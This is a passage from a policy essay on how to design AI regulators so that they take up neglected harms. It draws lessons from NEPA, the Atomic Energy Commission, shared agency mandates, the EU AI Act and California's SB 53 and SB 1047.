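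An agency might instead learn to measure what it has neglected. Biber doubts that many will do so unprompted, because their history and their staff's professional training favour the original mission. The strongest attempt to make agencies do this was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970. It requires every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions, and to develop ways of weighing effects that nobody has yet quantified. NEPA's first major test involved nuclear power.

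### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and a 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. The AEC both promoted the new industry and licensed its reactors. It treated radiation as the relevant danger, but reactors also release warm water, which can harm river life. When New Hampshire raised this concern about a plant on the Connecticut River, the AEC refused to consider the evidence because thermal pollution was outside its jurisdiction. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (Coffin, 1969).

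NEPA removed that excuse, but the AEC took eleven months to adopt full rules under it, and those rules limited the new duty. Staff would write an environmental statement for each plant, but the boards that held licensing hearings would ignore it unless someone raised an environmental issue. Nobody could raise non-radiological environmental issues at hearings announced before March 1971. The boards also had to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their environmental standards. If a plant already had a construction permit when the duty began, the AEC would not consider changes to the plant until the owner applied for an operating licence.

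In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1971), the court rejected all four restrictions. It held that the AEC had made "a mockery of the Act" in how it read its duty to consider the statements. The court also held that the AEC could not wait for objectors, because there would not always be one with the information, energy and money to challenge an omission. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) observed that the ruling implicitly warned all other federal agencies. The AEC stopped licensing plants for eighteen months while it changed its rules, according to Wikipedia's article on the case.

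The episode shows that a new mandate may achieve little until someone can enforce it. It also suggests that procedure can eventually change an agency's habits. Biber reports that agencies needed biologists and other specialists to write the statements, and that the Forest Service and Army Corps of Engineers hired more of them. These employees had different professional loyalties from the foresters and engineers around them. By 2002 federal agencies were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

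A similar law for AI could require any agency that tests, buys or restricts a model to publish a statement of its likely effects on discrimination, privacy and users' mental health. NEPA requires agencies to study environmental damage but not to prevent it, and a law modeled on it would likewise let an agency publish a thorough statement and then go ahead. The requirement would also be hard to apply to the Commerce Department's export control letters, which are secret.

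The AEC's other problem, which NEPA did not address, was that it both promoted reactors and regulated them. Congress split the agency through a law that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and an energy research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development.

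The division freed the safety regulator from one conflict of interest, but it did not make the regulator willing to consider every kind of harm. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a residents' group asked the NRC to consider the psychological harm of restarting the plant's undamaged reactor. The NRC had a safety mission, an environmental duty and no role in promoting nuclear power, but it refused to take evidence on that harm. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. It held that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and that fear of another accident was too remote from such a change.

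The American AI testing centre, CAISI, has a version of the AEC's conflict because it has "innovation" in its name and belongs to a department that promotes American business. Moving it out of that department might make its safety tests more credible. But an independent testing body could still treat emotional dependence much as the NRC treated fear. Pressure to promote an industry can also return, as it did in 2024, when Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

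### Several agencies with overlapping reach

Legislators could also give several agencies, each with a different primary goal, power over the same companies. The average US law already delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that such overlap can bring in more expertise and provide a backup if one agency fails. Overlap may also make capture harder, because an industry has to win over more officials.

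Their best example is a 2010 joint rule from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). NHTSA regulates cars' fuel economy and the EPA regulates their emissions, but the two had worked largely separately for decades. For the joint rule, they formed technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits. NHTSA revised several parts of its model because of EPA research, though each agency kept its own model. An agency built around crashes thus improved its work on another harm by borrowing from one that had studied it for longer. CAISI could similarly test chatbots with the FTC and a health agency.

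Coordination takes staff time, and Freeman and Rossi accept that it can fail. One agency may dominate the others, or each may neglect a problem and blame the rest. Some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis describe banks appealing to sympathetic regulators to hold back a stricter one. Agencies also leave many of their agreements with each other unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily tell who promised what.

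The arrangement works better when the agency in charge has to respond publicly to the others. Biber describes powers for a second agency that range from commenting on the first agency's decisions to effectively blocking them, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Stronger powers protect the neglected goal better but bring more delay and litigation.

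Even strong coordination may not help with a harm that no agency covers, such as adults' dependence on chatbots. Someone would need to have the specific job of finding such gaps.

### Scheduled reviews of scope

A law can require officials to reconsider its coverage at fixed intervals, so that nobody has to wait for a scandal or gather a majority to raise the question. The main laws and codes on AI all provide for some kind of review, but they differ in what officials can reconsider.

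| | What the review covers | How often | Who can widen the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Every year at first | The Commission can add high-risk uses within existing areas; new areas and new bans need legislation |
| EU code of practice | Each company's own safety framework | At least once a year | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
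| California's SB 53 | The definitions of frontier models and their developers | Every year from January 2027 | The state legislature |

The EU AI Act has the most useful clause for this purpose because it lets the Commission change which harms the law covers. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. In June 2025 the Commission asked the public whether that list or the list of banned uses needed changing. The clearest addition so far came from EU legislators instead. When they agreed in 2026 to delay the high-risk rules, they also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They were responding to a scandal over images made with the chatbot Grok, and would probably have acted without any review clause.

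SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it may change which companies the law covers but is not designed to change which harms. Companies must also review their frameworks every year, but catastrophic risk is the only harm the law requires those frameworks to address.

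Regular reviews give opponents repeated chances to weaken a law, and companies can reasonably complain that they cannot plan around a scope that changes every year. The EU reopened its AI Act in 2026 mainly to simplify and delay it. Longer intervals between reviews would reduce both problems, provided that each review covered the definition of harm and officials had to publish their reasons for leaving that definition unchanged.

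### Reports about harms outside the mandate

A review depends on the evidence available to it, and regulators tend to collect evidence about harms they can already punish. NHTSA's reporting order, for example, covered crashes but not incidents in which vehicles blocked ambulances. A legislature could address this by giving an agency the power to collect reports of harms it has no power to act on.

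The Consumer Product Safety Commission did this with injuries. It has long gathered records from a sample of hospital emergency departments to learn which household products hurt people. In 2000 it joined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in extending the system to injuries of all kinds, including those from cars, which it does not regulate. Collecting the extra records was fairly cheap because its staff were already reading the hospital files. But nobody at the commission needed the extra records for their main job. After staff cuts at the CDC in 2025, the commission stopped collecting records of car crash injuries and several other kinds outside its remit, much as Biber's theory would predict.

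California already has part of what an AI version would need. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But the reports cover only "critical safety incidents", which mostly means stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes that have already happened. The office could use the same form to collect reports of deaths, serious injuries and recurring complaints of any kind, and pass most of them to other agencies without investigating.

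Companies may resist reporting harms that could later appear in a lawsuit. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if discovering a dangerous property in a model brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. A duty to report should therefore apply regardless of what the company finds.

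### Petitions and lawsuits over omissions

Anyone can petition a US federal agency to write a rule, but petitions may achieve little, as EPIC's failed suits over drone privacy show. Courts are wary of ordering an agency to act, partly because making it put staff on one problem takes them away from another. Biber (2008), in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law*, uses this trade-off to explain how much courts defer to agencies and when they should intervene after an agency refuses to act.

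*Massachusetts v. EPA* was the main success for outsiders. In 1999 environmental and other groups petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant covered greenhouse gases, and that the EPA had to justify any refusal on grounds found in the statute. The EPA and NHTSA issued their joint rule in 2010. The petition worked because the statute was broad, Massachusetts could show an injury (it was losing coastline), and officials were willing to act by the time the case was over. It still took more than ten years, and in February 2026 the EPA revoked the scientific finding on which its greenhouse gas rules for cars depended.

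A law on AI could improve on this by setting a deadline for answering petitions and forbidding an agency to dismiss one just because the harm is outside its usual subject. Congress cannot abolish the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution, but it can give the right to petition to parties likely to meet it, such as states. The Supreme Court gave Massachusetts some extra consideration because it was a state, and state attorneys general already lead the cases against Meta and OpenAI. State legislatures have more freedom than Congress because the federal standing rule does not bind state courts.

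More lawsuits would have drawbacks. Organised groups might direct an agency's attention to the harms they care about, and companies could use the same rights to delay rules. The Supreme Court has also become less receptive to suits over what an agency failed to study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far an environmental review must extend.

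### The case for a narrow mandate

All these designs are meant to get a regulator to take up more harms, but there are good reasons to want one that does not. An agency needs biologists with security clearances to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and statisticians and employment lawyers to test whether it treats job applicants fairly. A small agency that tries to run both kinds of test may not do either well. Biber himself notes that a single clear mission can help government agencies motivate employees, some of whom accept lower pay because they believe in the work.

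A narrow duty also makes it easier for legislators to tell whether an agency is failing, because an agency with ten tasks can usually point to progress on at least one. This matters most for catastrophic harms, because society may not get a chance to correct a mistake. A narrow agency may also make fewer enemies. The FTC made enemies when it tried to restrict advertising to children, and the experience made it cautious for decades.

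California seems to offer a test of the political argument, since Governor Newsom vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risk and signed another a year later. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's carelessness caused such a harm.

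Both bills dealt with catastrophe, so a narrow framing of harm cannot explain why only one became law. They differed more in what they required of companies. SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans but dropped its general duty of care. In his veto message, Newsom even criticised SB 1047 as too narrow in one respect, because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The industry had also lobbied hard against SB 1047, and two cases are too few to separate all these influences.

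Two other disputes fit the same explanation. Colorado's legislature removed the duty of care from its law on AI discrimination, and the House and Senate still disagree over a proposed duty of care for children's safety online. In all three cases, legislators found it easier to agree on disclosure than on an open-ended duty to prevent harm. This suggests a compromise in which an AI agency would collect reports and publish findings on a wide range of harms, but could stop a product only over a few severe ones. The agency could keep its specialists and clear tests for those severe harms, while its broader reporting role might provoke less opposition because it would need fewer enforceable duties.

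### A new agency or the existing ones

Existing regulators know the settings in which people use AI. A banking regulator understands loans, and a labour regulator understands hiring. But neither has much reason to study a general-purpose model before a bank or employer adopts it. A new agency could do that, though its founders would have to decide where its jurisdiction ends.

The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* compares AI with medicines to show how hard it is to define what an AI regulator should cover. A drug company must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can market a drug, so the FDA knows which products to examine. AI has no single approval point like this. If a law covered every company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart would count as an AI company. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations,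 just above the largest model then in use, so it excluded every system that could already be hurting people.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject computing power as the main test. In September 2024 OpenAI released a small model, o1-mini, that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They propose regulating companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. The regulator could then require these companies to regularly disclose new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, without having to decide what counts as a new model. It could also examine risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

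Their proposal concerns frontier risks, and they do not present it as a way to deal with discrimination or dependence. But it separates which companies a regulator can reach from which harms matter. A company-based law would let officials investigate a new harm at a firm they already supervise, whereas a model-based law requires them to first define a dangerous model, and that definition tends to specify the harm. SB 53 is a hybrid, because it covers developers of models above a computing threshold but applies its main duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

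Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company-based regulator would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. It would also miss employers that buy cheap hiring software, so sector regulators would still be needed. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against extending rules for users of AI too far. Under a Texas bill considered in 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

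Merging the sector regulators' AI work into one agency would not remove these boundary problems. Freeman and Rossi note that the Department of Homeland Security combined parts of more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and that disputes over jurisdiction continued inside it. Dividing the work, with public consultation, seems more promising. The new body would supervise the largest developers, existing regulators would handle particular uses, and each would have to respond in writing to the other's warnings.

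The new body's statute would also have to withstand legal challenges. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, so the AI Now Institute advises Congress to give an agency express authority to interpret its terms. The power to add new harms would have to be just as explicit. It would also need a limit, because a court could rule that Congress had delegated too much of its own power. One possible limit is the EU's test, which requires a new use to be at least as dangerous as those already listed. The institute also worries about funding. By one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies it regulates paid for 65% of the FDA's work, and an AI agency funded the same way might hesitate to investigate a harm that its largest funders preferred to ignore.

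### Political room to use new powers

A well-written statute may still change little. Solow-Niederman warns that without enough institutional and political room, "all the theoretical grants of power in the world" will have little impact. The FTC, for example, treated two fertility apps differently under the same ban on unfair practices. In 2021 it accused Flo only of deceiving users about sharing their health data. In 2023 it accused Premom of both deception and unfairness, arguing that disclosing such data could expose women to stigma and emotional distress or cause them to lose jobs or insurance. By 2023 the FTC had new leaders, and the Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion had made many people see fertility data as more sensitive.

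Solow-Niederman suggests that an agency can protect itself by starting where public agreement is strong or another law already supports its action. It can also pair a cautious accusation with a bold remedy. The FTC accused the photo app Everalbum only of deception, but made it delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. An AI agency could follow this advice on chatbots by starting with children, since both political parties already want to protect them. However, adults who depend on chatbots and workers who lose their jobs might then wait a long time for help.

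An agency's leaders can leave a broad mandate unused, as the FTC often did with its power over unfair practices. They would find it harder to ignore a statutory deadline or to stop companies from filing reports that the law requires. If the law also made those reports public, states, researchers and injured people could use them even if the agency did nothing, though Congress could still cut the funding for publishing them.
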